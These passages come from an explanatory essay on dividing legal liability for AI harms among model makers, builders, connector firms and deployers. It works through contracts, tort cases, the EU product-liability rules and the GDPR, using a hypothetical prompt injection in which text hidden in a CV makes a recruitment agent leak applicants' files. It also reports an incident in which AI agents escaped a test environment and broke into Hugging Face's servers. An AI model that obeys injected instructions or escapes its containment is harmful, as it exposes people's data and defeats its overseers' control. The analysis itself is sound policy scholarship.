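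*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidelines the Commission plans to publish, including one set on responsibilities along the supply chain and another on substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published either by early December 2026. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to write voluntary model terms for supplier agreements. Good guidelines could settle whether a hospital becomes the provider of an AI system by putting its logo on it, or what a builder should do if a search engine's supplier will not sign an agreement. They could not add penalties for suppliers or remove the exception for sellers that forbid high-risk uses, because lawmakers would have to amend the Act to do either.

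## Who pays for harm under contracts, court rulings and product liability

If a regulator fines the application builder under the EU AI Act, the money goes to the state, not to an applicant whose file the hospital's agent sent to a stranger. To get compensation, she has to rely on other law, mainly negligence, product liability and data protection. The companies' contracts then determine how much of the cost they can pass on to one another.

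### What model makers' contracts cover

Model makers sell access to their models on standard terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must judge whether the model's outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate. Neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither pays for lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses. These limits apply even when a party is negligent, as far as the law allows.

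OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 has a similar 12-month cap but is slightly more generous, because OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation and the cap does not protect a grossly negligent party. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect damages from the version dated 1 January 2026.

Both contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over leaked personal data. Their customers promise more in return. OpenAI's customers cover claims related to the applications they build, and Anthropic's cover claims related to their "inputs", meaning anything they or their users submit to the model.

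Because the poisoned CV is an input, a model maker that used either company's terms could ask the application builder to pay if an applicant sued the model maker. The 12-month cap would not limit the amount because it doesn't apply to indemnities. Under Anthropic's terms, the builder could reply that the indemnity excludes claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

Under OpenAI's separate terms for its own agents (*Service terms*, 2026), the customer is responsible for overseeing the agents appropriately and for the actions they take on its behalf. These terms would matter if the hospital used one of OpenAI's agents instead of the builder's software.

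The connector company could get an even worse deal if it offered its mailbox connector inside ChatGPT. It would have to accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which cover connectors that use MCP. These terms make the developer solely responsible for its connector and require it to reimburse OpenAI for third parties' claims relating to it. They cap OpenAI's liability to the developer at $100 but set no cap on the developer's liability to OpenAI. OpenAI may review connectors but does not have to monitor them.

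A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The hospital agreed to the builder's terms and perhaps never saw the model maker's, while the applicant agreed to neither. Under xAI's enterprise agreement (xAI, 2025), for example, its customers' users have no direct contract with xAI. The applicant therefore can't sue the model maker for breach of contract, but the cap doesn't limit what she can claim from it in negligence or product liability. The cap matters when a company that has paid her tries to recover the money from its supplier.

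There is a reasonable case for such caps. A model maker that earns a few thousand dollars from a builder cannot know whether the builder will connect the model to a mailbox or a bank account, and with unlimited liability it might refuse risky uses or charge everybody more. This argument is weaker for the indemnities, because the builder may have to cover a claim that results partly from a weakness in the model, which it can't retrain.

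### Following a standard as evidence of care

Under negligence law, a company has to pay if it owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and harmed them as a result. Courts use industry practice and technical standards as evidence of what is reasonable, but a company that followed them can still be found liable.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the captains would have heard the forecast and taken shelter, but few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He reasoned that an entire industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

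The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, also says in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* that following custom is evidence of care but does not rule out negligence. Some courts give standards even less weight in defective product claims than in negligence claims. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the makers of a scaffold, although the trial judge had not let them show the jury that the scaffold met industry standards.

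A builder that sold an agent without an approval step therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that its competitors also lacked one, or that MCP's consent rule uses a lower-case "must". It would also have to persuade the court that leaving out the step was reasonable, which would be hard if the step was cheap and the danger well known.

The applicant could also use standards as evidence. ETSI's standard requires System Operators to test an AI system before deploying it. If the hospital skipped the test, she could argue that it fell below what experts regard as a minimum, even if the hospital had never agreed to follow the standard, which is voluntary. Wording that only advised deployers to "consider" testing would help her much less, so a committee that softens a rule also weakens the evidence available to injured people.

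### When a standards body or certifier can be liable

William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in 1984. There was no direct test for the virus yet, but blood banks could have used a hepatitis test that would have caught many infected donations. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set the industry's standards and inspected and accredited its members, had not recommended the test.

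In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that the association owed patients a duty of care and upheld a verdict that found it 30% responsible. The court stressed that the association had a great deal of control over blood banks and that the state relied on its standards.

A New Jersey trial court had reached the opposite result in *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987). A man who had dived into a shallow pool sued the pool industry's trade association, which had published safety standards. The court found that the association owed him no duty, largely because it could not make its members follow the standards.

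The IETF is more like the pool association than the blood banks' association, because it can't make anyone adopt its protocols and doesn't inspect those who do. An AI platform that wrote safety rules for connectors, tested each one and excluded those that failed would be more like the blood banks' association. These rulings create an awkward incentive, because an organisation that does more to enforce safety takes on more legal risk. However, they come from one state, and American courts disagree about such cases.

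The best-known European case about a certifier concerns breast implants. The French company PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had audited PIP's quality system in visits it announced beforehand. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 (*Schmitt*, C-219/15) that a certifier had no general duty under the rules then in force to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the maker's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left national law to decide when a certifier that fails in its duties must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had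 been negligent towards other women.

An auditor who certified the builder under ISO/IEC 42001 would have similar arguments, because the audit covers the builder's management and does not have to include testing the agent. The applicant would need evidence that the auditor had ignored a warning sign, such as an earlier leak noted in the builder's records. If the builder had only assessed itself, as the EU AI Act allows for recruitment software, there would be no outside certifier to sue.

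### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective. The EU's new rules, in Directive 2024/2853, must be applied by member states from 9 December 2026. They cover products placed on the market after that date, while rules based on a 1985 directive still govern older ones. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software, but the new one covers it, including AI systems that customers use over the Internet.

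The directive would do little for the applicants in the original leak, so suppose instead that the hidden text makes the agent email malware to every applicant. One of them opens it at home and loses her family photographs. A specialist charges her €3,000 to recover what he can.

A person claiming compensation has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people could foreseeably use the product, how it interacts with other products and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements.

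The builder is the manufacturer of the recruitment software. The model maker is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the software defective. The same applies to the connector company if the builder agreed to the connection. The hospital isn't liable under the directive unless it put its own name on the software or substantially modified it, much as under the AI Act.

The liable companies are jointly and severally liable, so the candidate can claim the full €3,000 from any one of them. That company must then recover the others' shares. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce her claim, and no contract can exclude or limit it.

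The directive also makes the claim easier to prove:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the builder fails to disclose this evidence, if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
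- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it.

The companies can rebut each presumption. The rule on mandatory requirements gives the AI Act an indirect role in compensation, because a breach of the Act's cybersecurity requirements could trigger the presumption once they apply to recruitment systems in December 2027. A breach of a voluntary standard doesn't trigger it. But a product can still be defective even if its builder followed a harmonised standard.

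As the maker of a component, the model maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the model or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. It could argue that every language model is open to prompt injection, and that the defect was the builder's decision to let text from a CV trigger an email. The builder could reply that customers were entitled to expect a more resistant model. Without a standard for how much resistance is enough, a court would have to decide largely from expert evidence. Even if the model maker won, the candidate could still claim full compensation from the builder.

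The builder can also agree in advance not to seek repayment from the maker of a software component if that maker is a small company. This protects a small connector company, for example, from a claim it could not pay, but leaves the builder to bear the loss.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. A company that publishes a model for free while selling related services might struggle to show that it supplied the model outside commercial activity.

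Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property or data used only for work. Its preamble adds that privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves lead to liability.

The applicants in the original leak are therefore mostly excluded. The agent copied their files to a stranger without destroying them, and the preamble treats leaks separately from destruction of data. An applicant might have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised illness, but not if it only caused embarrassment. Someone whom the agent ranked unfairly would also need another legal basis for a claim.

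### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for harms like these. It would have covered fault-based claims against companies under national law, including claims over discrimination or privacy where that law allowed them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output.

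The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not foresee agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the proposal unnecessary. Consumer groups had criticised it as too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault.

Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. One objection to the withdrawal is that victims and companies now face as many as 27 national versions of fault law. The product rules don't solve this problem, because they exclude many of the harms that recruitment, credit and insurance systems are most likely to cause. Still, the proposal would not have created a right to compensation where national law had none, so its withdrawal mostly affects how victims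 can prove their claims.

### What American courts have decided

The United States has no federal law that divides liability for AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that courts are converging on the view that AI companies bear responsibility for their systems. Hilbert proposes tracing the human decisions behind a harmful output, from the choice of training goal to the deployer's safeguards, and dividing liability according to how much each decision shaped the result. Most of the rulings so far only let a case continue, so they are limited evidence of how courts would divide liability.

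In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with the chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the chatbot application as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech. Hilbert notes that Google, which didn't deploy the chatbot, remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. So a supplier further up the chain can face trial. But the ruling assumed that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product was defective or how the companies should share the cost.

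In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Hilbert writes that the court held liable a company that had deployed such software, but the July 2024 ruling only allowed a claim against the vendor to proceed.

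Under *Mobley*, a candidate whom the hospital's agent had ranked unlawfully might be able to sue the agent's builder as well as the hospital. The ruling would do little for someone whose file leaked. Hilbert also points out that the agency argument doesn't clearly cover the company that trained the model.

In a related case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, Hilbert reports that a jury awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube. The judge had distinguished design choices, such as features that maximise use, from decisions to publish other people's content, for which federal law protects platforms. The case shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for its product's design. But each company had built and run its own service, so the case doesn't show how a jury would divide responsibility among suppliers.

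California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The builder could therefore blame the hospital for switching off the approval step, but could not defend itself by claiming that the agent sent the files on its own.

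### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public at large. The state wants penalties and changes to how OpenAI works. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

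OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Much of the rest is still allegation. The California Attorney General claims that:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.
- OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading.
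- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Even the length of the attack is uncertain. According to the complaint, it lasted about two and a half days, but Hilbert describes a campaign of four and a half days with roughly 17,600 recorded actions. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

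That reply resembles the tug owners' position in *The T.J. Hooper*. If other labs have the same problem, it may be hard to solve, but OpenAI's precautions could still have been inadequate. The state's use of OpenAI's own policies and promises also matters. When a company publishes a safety policy, a court can measure the company's conduct against it, even where no technical standard exists. This could discourage companies from making specific promises unless a law requires them.

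The case may be of little use in working out how to divide responsibility along a supply chain. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test and run the agents, so it had no separate builder or deployer to blame. The suit also does not cover Hugging Face's losses, which the platform would have to claim itself. It could not do so under the EU's product directive, because only people, not companies, can get compensation under it.

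Other states have sued over harm to users, and their claims are also unproven. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. By mid-November at least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot, Boone reports.

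### Whom the applicant can sue

In the original hospital case, an applicant in the EU finds her CV, home address and salary history online. Her best claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to compensation when a breach of its rules causes them financial loss or distress.

| Possible defendant | Her best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
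| Person who planted the instruction | Deliberate wrongdoing | May have used a false name or have no money |
| Hospital group | GDPR, because it decided why and how to process her data | May prove that its security was appropriate |
| Application builder | GDPR, because it processed data for the hospital, or negligence | She must show that the builder broke one of its own duties |
| Connector company | The same | It carried out a request that had valid permission |
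| Model maker or the company running the model | The same, if it processed her data | She must link its own failure to the leak |

The hospital is the easiest to sue because she knows who it is and gave it her data. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation in charge of the data must prove that its security was appropriate. It cannot escape liability just because a criminal caused the leak, and a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. But a leak alone doesn't prove that the security was inadequate. In its defence, the hospital could produce any test results, list of approved addresses or instructions to recruiters that it had.

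Her compensation may be small. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025), a bank had sent a message meant for a job applicant to someone he knew. The Court of Justice accepted that fear or annoyance can be enough for compensation if the person proves it. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for people whose only harm was losing control of data that strangers copied from Facebook. Few people would sue alone for €100, but a consumer organisation may be able to sue on behalf of many people at once.

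If several companies are responsible for the same unlawful processing, the GDPR makes each of them liable to the person harmed for the whole loss. That person could collect everything from the hospital, which could then ask the others for their shares. If the hospital hired the builder to process the data and the builder hired the model maker, the builder is also liable to the hospital for the model maker's failures.

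Suppose 11 applicants receive €500 each and the hospital spends another €300,000 on investigators, lawyers and notifying people, for a total of €305,500. If its contract caps the builder's liability at a year's fees of €80,000, the hospital bears at least €225,500 itself. If the builder paid the model maker €40,000 in the past year, it can recover at most that amount under a cap of 12 months' fees, and probably nothing if the model maker sold its service "as is" and broke no specific promise. These numbers are invented. A large customer can often negotiate a higher cap for data leaks, but under standard terms most of the cost would stay with the hospital even if a court blamed the builder for the leak.

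In California, she could sue for negligence. If the hospital group is a for-profit business covered by the state's privacy law and failed to take reasonable security measures, she could also claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a loss. This applies only to certain data, such as Social Security numbers or medical information, so a leaked CV might not qualify.

California also divides damages for distress differently from the GDPR. Negligent defendants are jointly liable for an injured person's financial losses, but each pays damages for distress only in proportion to its own fault. Courts count an attacker's fault too, even if nobody can find him. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a stranger attacked a customer in a bar's car park. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar, so the bar had to pay only 20% of the damages for pain and distress.

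If a jury divided fault for the leak the same way, with 75% for the attacker who planted the instruction and 25% for the companies, an applicant with $10,000 in damages for distress could collect at most $2,500 from the companies. She would have to recover the other $7,500 from the attacker, whom she may never identify.

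## Are some duties left with nobody?

An applicant whose file has leaked can usually find somebody to sue, and in the EU that will probably be the hospital. But there may be somebody to sue even if nobody had the job of preventing the leak. A court decides who is liable for a harm after it has happened, while a standard, contract or regulation can assign the work of preventing it beforehand. People who disagree about gaps in responsibility for AI are often answering different questions, some about blame and others about prevention.

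### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought individuals could still be responsible, and wanted to judge each official by what that person had caused and chosen to do. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame the person at the top or the group as a whole.

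Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers in 1996. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own their software but accept no liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, revisits these barriers and argues that machine learning adds new difficulties.

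Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. He argued that if neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict or control what it will do, it is unfair to hold them responsible for its actions, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

The problem of many hands can arise with entirely predictable software if enough people worked on it, while Matthias's gap can arise when one person builds and runs a learning machine alone. The hospital's leak is mainly a problem of many hands, because prompt injection is a well-known attack and the companies could have prepared for it, even though nobody could have predicted the exact words hidden in the CV. Matthias's argument would apply more strongly if the agent had done something of a kind nobody had seen before.

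Some philosophers doubt that either problem often leaves nobody responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and mainly fault the method used to reach them.

### How far each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. The hospital knows the application builder and may know whose model the builder uses, but the model maker may never have heard of the hospital.

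Assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how the model maker produced the model and how the customer will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no company knows or controls enough of both. Assessing the parts separately is not enough, because a statistical guarantee that holds for one component may fail once that component is combined with others. The chain of services can also change from one use to the next, since the output of one service may determine which service the system calls next.

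They have no data on how often this leaves a risk unmanaged. They also wrote about a draft of the EU AI Act, and feared that a customer that changed a system's purpose would take on duties it could not perform, while the original maker would have none. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original maker to help, unless that maker has ruled out high-risk uses.

Cen and colleagues' map has 37,472 ties, excluding organisations that rarely recur. In one chain, ByteDance got access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. In their analysis of ties between companies, the best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of the ties. For ties that concern AI models, the figure is about 85%.

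Some of this concentration comes from the method, because the search started with large model companies. About 80% of the ties rest on a single document. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, they fully confirmed 45, found one error and could not check the other four. The map supports the idea that a change at a few companies could reach many others. But it doesn't show who has which duty, because it records a tie between a model maker and a builder the same way whether or not either tests the finished product.

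Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and most interviews lasted about an hour. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but they regarded dealing with it as somebody else's job, almost always somebody outside their own team.

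An engineer who published machine-translation demos did not think it was his job to look for biased translations. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client that deployed the service had the final responsibility. Another participant said he had no working time for responsible AI because nobody had told him to worry about it. Even people who worked close to the customer left this work to others. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that managers dealt with its clients, and thought he shouldn't be involved.

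There were exceptions. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a facial recognition system. One company cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically. Widder and Nafus found that contact with users and concern for reputation made people more willing to take responsibility.

The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed them before ChatGPT was released, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are now. But it is good evidence that people sometimes each assume the other will handle a duty. For example, the translation engineer relied on the next engineer, who could just as easily have relied on him.

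Poor records make such a misunderstanding harder to untangle afterwards. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), few AI supply chains have robust record-keeping, so each company can plausibly blame another, creating a "nobody's fault" environment. The same thing can happen inside one company, so the hospital would not necessarily be safer if one firm bought all four of its suppliers. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the causes of AI unaccountability into 20 themes, which include both gaps between organisations and responsibility spread too thinly among the teams of a single organisation.

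### Safety depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an AI output is safe depends largely on context the model lacks. For example, a model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, so deployers and others near the point of use have to provide much of the protection.

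The hospital case supports them. The model maker cannot know whether sending 11 CVs to an outside address is normal business, but the hospital can. However, the hospital may not know that its agent can take instructions from a CV. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation that uses an AI system. The supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may not know about the risk either, or the risk may appear only when several products work together.

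Only the last of these is a reason to give the deployer more of the work, since somebody has to test the products where they run. If a supplier knows about a weakness and hasn't disclosed it, the deployer first needs the supplier to do so. Some of the risk also comes from the model, since newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones in the same tests. The argument from context is therefore a good reason to give deployers some duties, but not to excuse model makers from theirs.

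### The cheapest way to prevent harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. Lawyers often call this party the least-cost avoider. It is often the company at the start of the supply chain if a single change there reaches every customer, but it can be another party.

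Suppose 5,000 organisations use the same recruitment agent and each receives 20 poisoned CVs a year. Without precautions, 5% of these 100,000 attacks succeed, causing 5,000 leaks. The model maker can cut the success rate to 1% by retraining the model, which costs $2 million a year. Or each deployer can stop 95% of its leaks by limiting the agent to a list of approved addresses, which costs $1,000 a year, but only 60% of deployers do this.

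| Precaution | Cost per year | Leaks prevented | Cost per leak prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker retrains the model | $2 million | 4,000 | $500 |
| 60% of deployers use a list | $3 million | 2,850 | about $1,050 |
| Both | $5 million | 4,570 | about $1,090 |

In this invented example, retraining costs less than a list and prevents more leaks. About 84% of deployers would have to use the list for it to prevent as many. Even among network operators, who are professionals, a smaller share than that use the filter against forged addresses.

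Once the model maker has retrained the model, the lists prevent only another 570 leaks, at a cost of more than $5,000 per leak. They may still be worth having as insurance. If attackers find a way around the retraining, the success rate goes back to 5% at all 5,000 organisations at once, and only those with lists are still protected.

The answer changes when the right precaution depends on the customer's business. Suppose retraining doesn't work, so the model maker spends the $2 million on blocking every email that would send several people's files to an outside address. This stops 90% of the leaks, or 4,500. But some customers are recruitment agencies, which routinely send batches of CVs to employers. If the block also stops a million legitimate emails a year, and each costs $10 in staff time, the total cost is $12 million, or about $2,670 per leak prevented.

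The lists now cost much less per leak prevented, because each deployer knows which addresses it deals with. The block prevents 1,650 more leaks than the lists but costs $9 million more, so it would be the better choice only if a leak did more than about $5,450 of damage.

This shows the main difficulty with Calabresi's test. A committee writing a standard has to guess the costs in advance, and the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may differ from one customer to the next. The cheapest precaution may also require two parties to act. For example, the builder could supply the list already switched on, and the hospital could fill in the addresses.

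### Courts can find somebody to pay

Many proposals to regulate AI assume that somebody must be in control. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, sums up the assumption as "surely there's an entity that can be held to account". The reviewer thinks Cobbe and colleagues have refuted it, but notes that the problem of many hands has already led some people to argue for strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless.

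There is a good case that courts can close the gap. Liability can be joint and several, which means that each company could have to pay the whole loss, and a judge doesn't have to find one company that knew everything. That risk gives companies a reason to agree on how to divide their duties before anything goes wrong.

But the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm only if it reaches a company that can act. An applicant with a small claim may never sue, and if she does, the suppliers' contracts may leave most of the cost with the hospital. The model maker could then keep selling the same model without paying anything. The EU's new product liability rules also exclude most leaks of personal data. So even if the applicant can always find someone to sue, this is weak evidence that anyone had a reason to prevent the leak.

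### When knowledge, control and duty are in different places

The opposing view is that the gap is real even if somebody eventually pays. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* follows the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both the knowledge and control to manage a risk. In AI supply chains, one company often has the knowledge and another the control. The paper would keep the organisation that uses the AI as the main responsible party, but also give suppliers duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

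Microsoft funded this research. It sells AI models and cloud services, so it has an interest in who bears the main responsibility, although the proposal would also give suppliers like Microsoft more duties than they have now.

This view can be taken too far, because separate knowledge creates a gap only when the party with the duty needs information or access that it can't get. No single person at an airline understands every part of an aircraft, yet airlines fly safely. Similarly, the hospital can limit where its agent sends email without knowing how the model maker trained the model. It would face a gap if it had to judge how well the model resists prompt injection and the model maker wouldn't release its test results.

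### Tracing responsibility back through the model

All four positions divide responsibility among companies. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that responsibility should also be traced through the model to the people whose judgement shaped it: those who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers, wrote its guiding principles, and set the thresholds that determine which safeguards it needs. He uses the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers down long after the engineer has gone home. In Singhal's view, training likewise keeps people's judgement in effect after they have moved on to other work.

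Singhal thinks a company that reports its model "went rogue" is presenting a gap in human judgement as the act of a machine. He wants incident reports to cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did. He says these decisions matter so much because skewed guidelines for ranking answers create the same flaw in every copy of the model, so no copy can catch another's mistake.

Many of these people had little power over the result. A contractor paid to rank answers could not have foreseen a leak at a hospital. Singhal takes this into account by holding people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. In practice, that would mean the managers who wrote the ranking guidelines and approved the release. An investigator of the hospital's leak could ask who at the model maker knew how often prompt injection succeeded, and who decided that the rate was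 low enough.

Singhal himself raises the objection that AI companies' safety frameworks already consider how customers will use a model and assign responsibility within the company. He replies that the company still chooses which risks to count, sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. This is a fair criticism of self-assessment, but his argument is about what should count as safety and does not settle how well the frameworks work. Tracing decisions inside the model maker also would not determine who should test the hospital's four products together.

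### Which duties are missing

A gap exists if nobody has a duty, if the wrong party has it, if each party thinks it is the other's, or if nobody checks whether it is met. A company that breaks a rule has not necessarily exposed a gap. Many websites ignore Global Privacy Control, for instance, but California law makes the duty clear and officials can enforce it.

By this test, two of the eight cases below are unassigned duties, two show no gap, and the other four are misplaced, mutually assumed or unchecked. Forged sender addresses are the hardest case to classify. Network operators know that filtering is their job and can do it, but they gain little from it. The case counts as unchecked here because outsiders can't reliably tell who filters, although the lack of incentive is at least as important.

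| Case | Kind of gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the hospital's four products together | Unassigned | Each supplier tests its own product, and ETSI's rule on testing the whole system is voluntary |
| Forged senders under the 2001 email standard | Unassigned | The standard mentions digital signatures as a remedy but requires nobody to supply them |
| Filtering forged sender addresses on the Internet | Unchecked | Operators have the duty, but outsiders cannot reliably see who performs it |
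| Isolating local MCP servers | Mutually assumed | "Deployments" could mean the builder or the hospital |
| Global Privacy Control in California | No gap | The law specifies which businesses must act, and the state can test their websites and sue |
| Checking training data under NIST's generative AI profile | Misplaced | Read literally, the labels give the task to deployers, who cannot see the data |
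| Ranking job applicants with a general AI assistant under the EU AI Act | Misplaced | The hospital probably becomes the provider of a system it cannot examine |
| Protecting applicants' files under the GDPR | No gap | The hospital must prove that its security was appropriate, and applicants can sue |

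## Four ways of making one party answerable

Standards bodies rarely enforce their own rules, but other organisations sometimes can. Browser makers block certificates from companies that break the rules, card networks charge fraud losses to the side with the older equipment, buyers write tables of duties into contracts, and legislatures name a responsible party. The AI industry has begun to copy all four methods, but often without the penalties.

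### Refusal by a gatekeeper

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and the browser shows a warning if a certificate comes from anyone else. Most authorities can issue a certificate for any address, so one careless authority can endanger any website. An industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, writes rules for issuing certificates but cannot punish anyone. Browser makers enforce the rules by removing authorities that break them from their lists.

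In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that an attacker had used one of them to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had detected the break-in in July but did not tell Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives this silence as a reason for removing the company completely from its list of trusted authorities, along with the active attacks and the unknown number of false certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates that year, but it reported them immediately and stayed on the list, so authorities had a reason to disclose their mistakes.

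Symantec was much harder to remove because it had about 30% of the market, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security weaknesses. Google alleged that Symantec had issued 30,000 certificates improperly, but Symantec admitted to only 127 suspicious ones. Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018, and Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

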